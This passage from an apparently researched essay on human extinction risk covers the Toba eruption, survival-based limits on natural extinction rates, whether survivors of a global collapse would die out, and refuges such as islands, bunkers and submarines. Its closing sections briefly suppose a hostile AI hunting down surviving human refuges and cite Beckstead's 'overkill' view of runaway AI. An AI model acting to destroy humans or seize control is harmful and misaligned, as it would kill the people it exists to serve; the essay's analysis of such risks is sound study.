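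The climate evidence improved greatly in July 2026. Most earlier records averaged conditions over decades, which could have hidden a few terrible years. Park and colleagues examined mud from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, where a dark layer and a light layer form each year. The light layers are mostly microscopic algae, which bloom in the cool dry season when deeper mixing brings up nutrients, so cooler and drier years usually leave thicker light layers. A 0.3 mm band of Toba ash marks the eruption, so the team could follow its effects season by season.

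After some 260 years with few light layers, the first dry season after the eruption left a light layer about 1.2 mm thick, and the next rains were poor. But layers that thick were not unusual in the following decades, and Park and colleagues conclude that the direct effects lasted at most about 18 months. Their best estimate is that the cooling was no more than about 0.5°C, and they put it certainly below 1°C. Cooling of more than about 2°C would have mixed the whole lake and left a different kind of sediment, which did not happen in the 450 years they studied. The chemical signal from Toba covered only about a quarter of the signal's range over those years. The 0.5°C figure assumes that the signal grows roughly in proportion to the cooling.

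Evidence from a single lake doesn't show what happened everywhere. The eruption took place in the northern winter, which probably worsened the cooling over the northern continents, and Park and colleagues make an exception for places under thick ash, including parts of India. But near-extinction would have required disaster in Africa too, and eastern Africa seems to have had a drought of less than two years.

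Toba may still have wiped out people in some regions. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (Bretzke, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a site in the United Arab Emirates where people lived about 125,000, 59,000, 35,000 and 16,000 years ago. At another site 15 km away, occupation ended about 80,000 years ago. That leaves a gap of about 20,000 years, after which people made their tools quite differently. Bretzke and colleagues suggest that the eruption could have caused a local extinction. But no evidence links the start of the gap to the eruption, and mineral growth in a cave in the region stopped about 78,000 years ago, a sign that the land was already drying out. People may have died out or left because they ran short of water.

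### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Whatever happened at Toba, humans have lived through every eruption, asteroid impact, epidemic and ice age since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to calculate how high the natural risk could plausibly be. If the risk has a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The rate that would have made 200,000 years of survival a one-in-a-million event is therefore

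e^(−μ × 200,000) = 1/1,000,000, so μ = ln(1,000,000)/200,000 = 13.8/200,000 ≈ 0.000069

or roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. A higher rate would make our survival even more surprising. The limit is stricter for anyone who rejects rates that give survival less than a 10% chance, or who starts counting earlier.

| Start of the record | Length of the record | Yearly risk that gives survival a 10% chance | Yearly risk that gives survival a one-in-a-million chance |
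|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* fossils from Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 amounts to about 0.1% per century. The last row is based on the survival of at least one human species, and several others died out during those 2 million years.

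Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Even high estimates of the fossil extinction rate for mammals are below two extinctions per million species per year. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about once every 17,000 years, which means *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen.

### Only survivors can look back

If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to calculate the risk, so anyone who does calculate it will find that their ancestors survived, however bad the odds were. This *observation selection effect* might seem to make the record of human survival worthless as evidence.

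Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of the record is still informative. If species lasted 1,000 years on average and needed a million years on average to develop science, which could arrive at any time by chance, nearly all of them would die out first. The few that developed science would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they would have a short history. Humans have a long history, which is evidence that the risk was low. In this model, the selection effect can raise the one-in-a-million limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The 10% limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

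The objection is much stronger if science cannot develop early. If it always takes 195,000 years, every species that can ask the question must have survived that long, so only the last 5,000 of humanity's 200,000 years count as evidence. The one-in-a-million limit then becomes 13.8/5,000, or about 1 in 360 per year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed schedule implausible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is one in hundreds of millions. Anyone who believes humans were that lucky has little reason to rule out that they could have developed science early by luck. The timing of cultural change also seems to have varied widely. Some Africans made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

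Other species provide a separate check on how destructive Toba was, since humans would be here to study them whether or not those species had suffered. If Toba had been so destructive that only extraordinary luck saved humans, other large animals should show signs of the damage. Most great apes show no population bottleneck at that time, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions.

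### Why the record does not cover new threats

The limit applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 81 years, so the same formula, with the 10% standard, rules out only extinction risks from them above about 2.8% a year, or 1 in 35. For a technology that does not exist yet, t is zero and e^(−μt) equals 1 whatever the rate, so past survival provides no evidence about its risk.

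New risks could easily exceed the natural limit. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit. Modern life can also make an old hazard worse, for example when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. The record still helps a little in such cases, because anyone who puts the yearly extinction risk from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the natural limit allows.

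Humanity's 200,000-year record of surviving natural disasters is an even poorer guide to whether it could survive a deliberate attacker. People in one region can live through an eruption or drought that kills everyone in another. But an attacker who wanted everyone dead could find the places that the first attack missed and strike again, and no natural disaster has tested whether humans could survive that.

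The closest precedent may be the extinction of other human species, some of which our ancestors probably drove to extinction, perhaps without meaning to. Neanderthals had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so an estimate based on that record would have put their extinction risk low even shortly before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

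## Could the survivors of a global collapse die out?

A catastrophe that killed almost everyone would cause extinction only if the survivors died out too. In a 2020 post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez concluded that humanity would probably survive even if only one person in 10,000 did. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

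Rodriguez uses "collapse" to mean that nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems stop working for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate, as in a pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
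| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling, as after a nuclear war | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling, as after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In one sentence of the post, she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the 99.99% case, but this is a slip, since she calls it "fairly unlikely" in both her summary and her conclusion.

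Rodriguez doubts that losing half the population would cause a worldwide collapse. A commenter on her post agreed, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farms and power plants running. Another replied that workers might stay at home for fear of infection, so essential services could fail even with enough people alive to run them.

If the collapse happened, she expects people would fight over the remaining food until the survivors were few enough to live on what was left. Commenters thought this too optimistic, since people also fight out of revenge or fear that the other side will attack first. But fighting would have to kill almost everyone to cause extinction, and even the 90% case leaves more than ten times as many people as the Second World War killed.

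### Leftover food and the skills to replace it

Survivors could live for a while on the supplies left by the dead. Rodriguez calls this time the *grace period*, a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026) cites an estimate that the world stores about nine months' worth of food. That would feed 800 million people for seven and a half years, or for a little over three if the war destroyed 55% of the stocks, as Rodriguez assumes. With 800,000 survivors, most of the food would spoil before anyone could eat it.

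These figures are rough. Rodriguez later gave a much lower estimate, saying that the grain would last only a week or two if half the population survived (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). But the uncertainty matters least when almost everyone has died, because even small stocks would then last for years.

Once the supplies ran out, survivors would have to produce their own food, and they might fail. Rodriguez cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's accounts of fit, well-equipped European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. In Australia, the Burke and Wills expedition had to rely on nardoo, a plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless it is prepared correctly. The Narváez expedition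 failed even in Florida, where food was plentiful.

However, one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could carry on, 50 to 100 million people could still feed themselves. Others could learn from them or from books. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge the explorers had lacked and found almost all of it. Mastering a skill is much harder than reading about it, but survivors would have advantages the explorers did not. Most would be in familiar surroundings, with knives, lighters and containers lying around, and would have some time to practise.

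The explorers are a better guide to what would happen in a nuclear winter, because farmers' knowledge suits the climate they live in. Jehn reports that most crops would be outside their usual climate range. Some cold-tolerant crops could probably grow in the tropics, but a commenter on Rodriguez's post pointed out that people mostly plant them far from there. Without long-distance transport, tropical farmers might lack the right seeds even if they know how to farm.

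Even so, each expedition was one group in one place. For humanity to die out, every farming village and fishing community would have to fail as well.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear winter is the best-studied catastrophe of this severity. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain wouldn't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

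The higher estimate comes from a simulation in which 4,400 warheads produce 150 million tonnes of soot. The explosions kill about 360 million people. At the worst point, the main crops yield around 90% fewer calories, and more than 5 billion people have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. The simulation assumes countries stop trading food and adapt only a little. Even then, roughly a billion of the 6.7 billion people in it survive, so this famine is less deadly than Rodriguez's 90% case.

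Jehn describes work by Rivers and colleagues (2024), who found that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many and perhaps all of the famine deaths. Seaweed, greenhouses and relocated crops could provide much of the food. Jehn sees the main obstacles as political, since frightened governments might ban exports when other countries most needed them.

Scientists also disagree about the soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory predict much milder effects, but Jehn notes that other researchers cannot easily get the data and code to check those predictions. The more alarming forecasts are also open to doubt, because they come from a few researchers and often use the same climate simulations. Estimates of how well modern cities would burn vary so much that nuclear winter could be anything from impossible to certain.

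The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, did no modelling of its own. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the effects on society. It also considers the use of about half of countries' arsenals more likely than the full use that some earlier studies had assumed. Vilhelmsson and Baum's *Public health and nuclear winter* (2023) adds that nobody knows how well people would cope, because there has never been a nuclear winter.

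At the other extreme, some estimates of the death toll approach the whole human population. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon at Stanford University, gives a range from no deaths to the death of everyone on Earth. Explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and failed harvests and social breakdown could kill perhaps ten times as many. That would be several billion deaths, which could still leave a billion or more people alive.

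The cold would also be less severe in the Southern Hemisphere. According to Rodriguez, models of a war between the United States and Russia suggest that temperatures would fall by 5–10°C there, compared with 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere. Farming would probably still be possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa.

She assumes that the cooling would last ten years at most. That limit is uncertain because most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, and the National Academies raise the possibility that growing ice cover could make the cold last much longer. People have survived ice ages, but the survivors of a collapse would also have lost most of their tools and institutions within the same decade.

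Radioactive fallout is a smaller threat to the species. A 1983 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal to adults. Rodriguez puts today's US and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which would reduce the share to 7.5% if fallout rises in proportion to explosive power. Many people live on that land, but most of the world would escape lethal doses. Abandoned nuclear reactors could also melt down, but there are only about 440 civilian ones, and Australia has one.

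### Too few and too far apart

With 800,000 survivors, distance would be a bigger problem than food. If they lived in bands of ten, few bands could last long without finding partners elsewhere. Rodriguez calculated that a band of ten would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to find another band, while a group of 100 would have to search one about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area.

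This calculation spreads people evenly over the land and leaves out mountains and seas, which makes it look easier for groups to meet than it would be. It also leaves out factors that would help them meet, since survivors would gather around rivers, roads and the remains of cities, could light signal fires, and could drive for several years before the fuel went bad. They might avoid one another for fear of disease, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation. Only a few groups would have to join up to reach the few hundred people that a lasting population probably needs.

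Droughts, storms and epidemics would kill some of these groups. Rodriguez expects these shocks to reduce the population to tens of thousands within decades, but they rarely strike everywhere at once. The deadliest year for natural disasters in the past century was 1931, when they killed about 3.5 million people, less than 0.2% of the world's population.

She chose her turning point of 80,000 to 8,000 survivors by judgment, without a calculation. Both numbers are well above what genetics alone would require, so the estimate mostly reflects her fear that food shortages and natural disasters would kill the last groups. She sounded more optimistic when she spoke to Wiblin and Harris. She told them that even 80,000 people would be spread around the world in groups of perhaps 5,000, and she found it hard to describe how all of them would die.

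### If each group has a 99% chance of dying out

Rodriguez used a simple calculation to show how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If there are N groups and each has a probability p of dying out, independently of the others, then

P(extinction) = p^N

Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same 8 million people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%.

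Larger groups make extinction more likely in this calculation because it gives both sizes of group the same 99% chance of dying out, which is a much harsher assumption for the larger ones. If a group of 100,000 consisted of ten independent communities of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all ten would die out is only about 90% (0.99¹⁰). Rodriguez doesn't find 99% believable for groups of 100,000, and says she would go no higher than 80%.

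If 800,000 people survived in eight groups of 100,000, and each group had an 80% chance of dying out, the chance of all eight dying out would be 17%. If they survived in 80 groups of 10,000, and each had a 90% chance of dying out, which is Rodriguez's upper limit for groups of that size, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000. So her conclusion about this case depends heavily on whether survivors form a few large settlements or many small ones.

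### When one cause reaches every group

The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', and its most reassuring results depend on this. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of something that kills every group. If c is the probability of that shared cause, then

P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × p^N

| Number of groups | Chance of extinction if each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out | Chance of extinction with an added 5% chance of a shared cause |
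|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 93% |
| 80 | 45% | 48% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 8,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

If there is a 5% chance that a shared cause kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Most people would call such a cause unlikely, but with 800 groups it makes extinction more than 150 times as probable as it would be without a shared cause.

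A shared cause can make extinction much more likely even if it wouldn't kill everyone by itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that conditions after the collapse give each of the 800 groups a 90% chance of dying out, and a 10% chance that conditions are so bad that each has a 99.9% chance. On average, a group then has a 91% chance of dying out, which is lower than the 99% in Rodriguez's example. But extinction is far more likely than in that example, at about 4.5%, because all 800 groups die out 45% of the time in the bad case. Multiplying the groups' average chances together can therefore greatly understate the risk when we are unsure how hard life would be after a collapse.

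Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation underestimates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, and gives some reasons they might be. A nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and survivors everywhere might be too traumatized and distrustful to cooperate. They might also all end up in one habitable region, such as part of Australia, where a single drought or attack could reach them all.

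Links between groups would probably be strongest during the collapse itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* describes how closely today's food, water, energy, trade and financial systems depend on one another, so that even a limited nuclear war could cause failures far from any explosion. This is a good reason to expect a very high death toll. But once trade and travel had stopped, a failed harvest or an outbreak in one place would do less harm elsewhere. It is therefore fairly reasonable to treat scattered groups' chances of surviving local droughts and diseases as independent. That would be a bad assumption if an enemy, human or AI, were searching for the groups one after another.

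### Beyond the first generation

Rodriguez estimated only the chance that a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She did not consider extinction caused by a second, unrelated catastrophe or extinction after centuries of stagnation. Even within those limits, she calls her work a first step. She spent one to ten hours on most questions and warns that her estimates of supplies rest on particularly poor sources.

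She told Wiblin and Harris that the population could recover quickly by historical standards. At 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, 800,000 people would become 8 billion in a little over 400 years. She estimates that early farming societies, which grew more slowly, would have taken 240 years to make up for a 90% loss. At that rate, growing from 800,000 to 8 billion would take nearly a thousand years.

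Technology might take longer. Rodriguez's best guess is a couple of thousand years at most, since survivors would know that machines were possible and would have old ones to study. But people don't always copy what they can see. Roman concrete buildings stood for centuries before anyone used a modern equivalent, around 1800.

A delay of 2,000 years would probably not expose humanity to much natural danger. Based on the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival, the risk of natural extinction over that time would be at most about 2%, or 13% on their most cautious standard. But those limits describe a species spread over large parts of the world, and might be too low for a few thousand people in one region.

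Human-made dangers could be worse. A commenter on Rodriguez's post argued that some groups might regain nuclear or biological weapons before anyone had restored the treaties, governments and balance of power that once restrained their use. Rodriguez worries about repeated cycles, in which people rebuild, fight another war with new weapons and collapse again. People might survive any one collapse, but each new one would be another chance for the last few groups to die out.

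## Islands, bunkers and submarines as refuges

A refuge is a natural or built place whose inhabitants could survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. A single cause could wipe out scattered groups of survivors if it reached them all, so a refuge would help most if it kept that cause out. Large islands, bunkers and submarines might do this in some catastrophes, but they would be much less useful against an enemy that searched for survivors.

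### The case for building refuges

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) that refuges are worth building if people differ a lot in their ability to survive a disaster. In the record of past wars, a war ten times as deadly is only about 2.6 times as rare, and Hanson extended this pattern to disasters that kill most of the world's people.

If everyone were equally vulnerable, a disaster strong enough to kill nearly everyone would usually kill everyone. Under that assumption, Hanson's figures give about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. A refuge would rarely matter, because few disasters would leave humanity close to the line between survival and extinction.

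For the case where people vary a lot, he used the formula

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where D is the number of deaths, S is the severity of the disaster and T is the total population. Small disasters kill about S people, but a disaster with S equal to the whole population kills only half of it. To leave just 100 people alive out of 8 billion, S would have to be about 80 million times the population. The yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone falls below 1 in 3 million, and the chance of one that leaves fewer than 100 people is about 1 in 500,000.

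Hanson assumed that humanity needs 100 survivors living near one another. If so, some disasters would leave slightly too few, and a refuge could make up the difference. Halving the number of people needed would make extinction about 25% less likely, which is one reason he suggested storing sperm. He also wrote that reducing the number from 1,000 to 10 would make extinction 50 times less likely, but his formula gives only about 6.6 times. These figures are not forecasts, because no war in the data came anywhere near killing most of humanity.

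A hundred people could not run an industrial economy, so Hanson proposed filling refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. They could take turns living in the refuge to keep their skills fresh. He thought their descendants might need up to 20,000 years to return to today's population and productivity, a delay he considered minor compared with extinction.

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra describe an ideal refuge as one cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. People would have to live there all the time, because a catastrophe might come without warning. They would need to make their own food, perhaps by chemical synthesis, which takes less energy than growing plants. An underground refuge would overheat unless it could release its waste heat into rock,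 groundwater or ice.

Refuges are a very expensive way to save the lives of the people inside. Suppose, for illustration, that a refuge for 1,000 people costs $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving them when everyone else dies. On average, it would save one life for $1 billion. But it would also give all future generations a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing. The case for refuges therefore depends on how much those generations matter and whether 1 in 1,000 is close to the true chance.

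### Beckstead's reply

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015) doubted that a new refuge would often make the difference between recovery and extinction, because several things would all have to be true. The table lists them in order, with invented percentages to show how quickly the overall chance shrinks. Each percentage assumes that everything above it has happened.

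| What has to be true | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| A global catastrophe happens this century | 10% |
| It wipes out ordinary towns, farms and villages everywhere | 1% |
| The people in the new refuge survive it | 20% |
| No existing shelter, submarine crew or remote people would have carried on anyway | 30% |
| The people in the refuge can come out and rebuild | 50% |
| **All of these** | **0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000** |

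The second and third conditions are in tension, because a catastrophe that can kill everyone outside is more likely than most to reach people inside the refuge too. Beckstead calls it "overkill" when a catastrophe would also destroy the refuge, and "underkill" when so many people survive elsewhere that nobody needs it.

He went through the catastrophes other writers had proposed and found few between these extremes. Earthquakes and hurricanes are too small. Runaway self-copying machines or a disastrous physics experiment would destroy the refuge. A nearby supernova could damage the environment for longer than people could stay inside. After a famine or social collapse, survivors elsewhere would have far more food, tools and skills than any refuge could hold. A refuge might still help in those cases by hiding its food from looters or keeping people with the right skills together.

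That left two catastrophes in which the people in a refuge might be the only survivors. One is a war with cobalt bombs, nuclear weapons designed to produce long-lasting fallout. Radioactive cobalt loses half its strength every 5.26 years, so it would take about 35 years to fall to 1%, and most shelters hold at most about a year's food. But there is no public record of anyone building such a bomb, and the fallout would probably spread too unevenly to kill everyone. The other is an engineered pandemic. To kill everyone, it would have to reach even people who avoid contact with the outside world.

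Some people already live in places that could serve as refuges. According to Beckstead's figures, now over a decade old, Switzerland has bunkers with room for its whole population, and the United States has 59 nuclear submarines. Each submarine typically carries more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. There are also more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who don't depend on modern supplies and might never meet an infected outsider.

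Bunkers and submarines are better at keeping people alive for a few months than at restarting a population. The American government bunker at Mount Weather was originally for men only, and submarine crews have been mostly male. A crew of 95 men and five women would have an effective population size of only 19, so finding other survivors would improve its chances. Remote peoples, by contrast, are already whole communities. Beckstead wonders whether they would ever rebuild an industrial civilization, but they could prevent extinction without doing so.

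Beckstead makes a strong case that refuges are not an all-purpose safeguard, but they could still be worth the money even if their chance of preventing extinction is small. If a trillion people could live in the future, a 1 in 33,000 chance of saving that future is worth about 30 million lives on average. Beckstead responds with a conjecture that preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or preparing emergency food supplies, would probably do more good. He also considers only one catastrophe at a time, and a refuge could matter more if a second disaster struck when few people were left.

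### Food on islands in a nuclear winter

Large islands have an advantage as refuges because whole societies already live on them. The surrounding sea also keeps them warmer when something blocks the sun. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* (Wilson, Valler and colleagues, 2023) used a climate reconstruction to compare 30 large islands with places at the same latitude on the continents. In 1816, the year after the eruption, the islands cooled by 0.39°C on average, while places 1,000 km inland cooled by 0.57°C. Islands in the Southern Hemisphere cooled least. The differences are small, and the reconstruction relied on climate models alone for nearly half the islands.

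A severe nuclear winter would be a much harder test. In the 2022 preprint of a study of island refuges, Boyd and Wilson calculated how much food each island nation could still produce after the simulated war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Only five of 38 could produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, which they counted as enough for a country to feed itself.

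| Country | Kilocalories per person per day, normally | In the worst nuclear winter | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

The journal version revised some of these figures but kept the main conclusions. The totals assume that farms still have fuel and that people share the food fairly. Both could be difficult in New Zealand, which imports all its refined fuel, has closed its only oil refinery, and moves nearly all its food by road. Much of its surplus is milk powder, which requires large factories and daily milk collections from farms.

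Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, asked whether New Zealand could live on crops that tolerate frost. At current production, these crops would meet 74% of the population's energy needs if a war caused no nuclear winter, but only 29% in the worst nuclear winter considered. With enough seed, fuel and time to plant, the country could feed everyone on wheat and a few carrots, using 19% of its cropland in normal conditions or 48% in the worst case. The grasses that feed its sheep and cattle also tolerate frost, so it would probably have some meat and milk as well.

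Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not keep most of its technology and institutions. Boyd and Wilson disagree, arguing that machines would break down and nobody could import the parts. They think the country could fall back to something like 18th-century farming. Wilson told The Irish Times (*Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’*, 2023) that he worried about "a false security". Boyd said in a University of Otago press release (2023) that preserving an industrial society there would take long planning.

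This disagreement is about civilization, and the prospects for bare survival are much better. New Zealand has about 5 million people. If 90% of them died, 500,000 would remain, far more than any estimate of the minimum viable population. For humans to then go extinct, almost all of the remaining farms and fishing villages would have to fail, both there and in Australia, Vanuatu and everywhere else.

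### Western Australia and China during the pandemic

COVID-19 partly tested whether a place can keep a disease out. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) describes a study by the geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams of Western Australia and China from March 2020 to January 2022. China had an estimated 1,358 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 98,556 in the United States and 142,365 in India, where many people caught the virus more than once. Western Australia officially recorded 48.8 per 100,000, which isn't directly comparable because official counts miss some cases, but the gap is enormous.

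The two places have little else in common. Western Australia is democratic and sparsely populated, and a desert separates it from the rest of Australia. China is authoritarian, densely populated in many areas, and has long land borders. Baum and Adams concluded that a refuge does not have to be an island if its government can close the borders and people want to keep the disease out.

A wider comparison supports them, though not very firmly. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers 193 countries and territories, five of which clearly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. In 2020 and 2021 these five had about two fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the others had 166.5 more. But four of the five are islands, and islands did better in general. Longer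 border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, and the association weakened after adjusting for government corruption.

Neither Western Australia nor China lasted as a refuge from COVID-19. *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19* (Berman, Algar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Western Australia kept its border closed for 697 days, but that the Omicron variant arrived in December 2021, before the border reopened in March 2022. The paper's simulations also suggest that regional travel restrictions would not have stopped the virus from spreading from Perth, the state capital, to remote towns. *Pandemic Refuges*, a summary from Baum's institute, GCRI, notes that China also struggled to contain Omicron.

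A disease that threatened everyone's life would give governments a stronger reason to keep borders shut, and Western Australia chose to reopen when most people there could expect to survive infection. But both places traded with the outside world throughout the pandemic. Baum and Adams welcome this trade because it lets a refuge help everyone else. If the rest of the world were dying, the trade would collapse, and any ship that still came might bring the disease. The virus escaped several times from quarantine facilities for travellers in Australia and New Zealand, and such escapes would be far more dangerous with a deadlier disease.

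### Why no place withstands every hazard

The broadest comparison of possible refuges is an August 2026 review by Jehn and colleagues. They kept 75 of the 3,200 documents found in a database search, and specialists added 77 that the search had missed. The team recorded anything these 152 documents linked to resilience, then counted how often each country came up, either by name or because it had the features they described.

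Australia came out best in the review, as the only country described in the documents as resilient to all three types of catastrophe: loss of sunlight, loss of infrastructure, and disease. It is far from most likely nuclear targets, grows a lot of food in several climates, has its own coal and gas, and has had no volcanic eruption on its mainland for thousands of years. But it depends on imported fuel and medicine, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target.

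Many features that help in one catastrophe do harm in another. An island can shut out a disease, but if its power grid fails, help and spare parts are far away. Industry can turn wood or natural gas into emergency food, but it needs electricity and computers. Small farms that use little fertilizer would lose less output if supplies stopped, but they produce less in normal times. Tasmania might be a refuge within a refuge during a nuclear winter, but it is in one of the zones most exposed to solar storms, which can damage power grids.

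Jehn and colleagues stress that the count isn't a ranking. They included a factor even if it was mentioned only once, and a small group of researchers wrote much of the work on Australia and New Zealand. One of them, Matt Boyd, also co-wrote the review. Countries such as Uruguay might do as well if researchers studied them as closely.

Every place is vulnerable to some hazard, but extinction requires a hazard, or a combination of them, that reaches every place, so the review is not evidence that extinction is easy. The review also measures how well societies keep working, a much higher standard than whether anyone survives. The table below applies the lower standard. Its entries are rough judgments that draw on Jehn and colleagues, Beckstead, and Boyd and Wilson.

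| Hazard | Australia and New Zealand | Stocked bunkers | Submarines at sea | Remote peoples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and winter | Good: enough food, but fuel runs short | Good at first, but the cold outlasts the food | Good for about three months | Far from targets, but food may fail |
| Huge volcanic eruption | Good, though New Zealand has volcanoes of its own | Good at first, but the cold may outlast the food | Good for about three months | Depends on distance and climate |
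| Asteroid impact | Depends on where it hits; tsunamis threaten the coasts | Good away from the impact | Good away from the impact, for about three months | Depends on where it hits |
| Worldwide loss of electricity | Good for food, poor for fuel and medicine | Good while supplies last | Good while supplies last | Very good |
| Pandemic | Good if borders close in time | Good if nobody inside is infected | Good if nobody on board is infected | Good unless someone brings the disease |
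| An enemy searching for survivors | Poor: easy to find | Poor once found | Better while hidden, but crews need food | Poor: little defence once found |

### When something searches for survivors

The first five hazards in the table don't respond to where people are. Soot won't thicken over New Zealand just because people are still alive there, and a virus reaches a remote island only if something carries it. People are safe from these hazards if their refuge lasts until the danger has passed. An enemy hunting for survivors, however, could choose a different weapon for each refuge and wait for people to come out.

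This greatly reduces the benefit of having many refuges. If a natural catastrophe gives each of 100 refuges an independent 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 38,000. With 200 refuges, it is about 1 in 1.4 billion. Now suppose instead that an enemy has a 10% chance each year of finding and destroying any given refuge. If N is the number of refuges at the start, the expected number left after t years is

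N × 0.9ᵗ

With 100 refuges, the expected number remaining falls to one after about 44 years. With 200, that takes about 50 years, so doubling the number of refuges adds between six and seven years.

The real outcome could be worse, because one captured list might reveal many refuges at once, or better, because submarines can move, people might fight back, and the enemy might stop looking. If it gave up after ten years, about 35 of the original 100 refuges would probably remain. How long it would keep searching depends on what it wanted, because finding the last few thousand people might take more resources than the threat they posed would justify.

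A refuge is hard to keep secret for long. The United States government hid a bunker for members of Congress beneath the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia until a journalist exposed it in 1992. An underground refuge also has to release heat, which might give it away. Baum and colleagues recommend secrecy mainly as protection from desperate survivors outside, who would have fewer ways to search than a government or an advanced AI. Large islands cannot be hidden, and Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* points out that people can still reach them by air and sea, although underground shelters on a very remote island might offer more protection.

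Humans could also attack people in refuges. Beckstead imagines someone who wants to kill everyone and so flies over isolated peoples, spraying them with a disease. He classes runaway AI as an "overkill" catastrophe because a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. This is plausible if the AI already controls the world's aircraft, satellites and factories and wants everyone dead, but he doesn't argue for either assumption.

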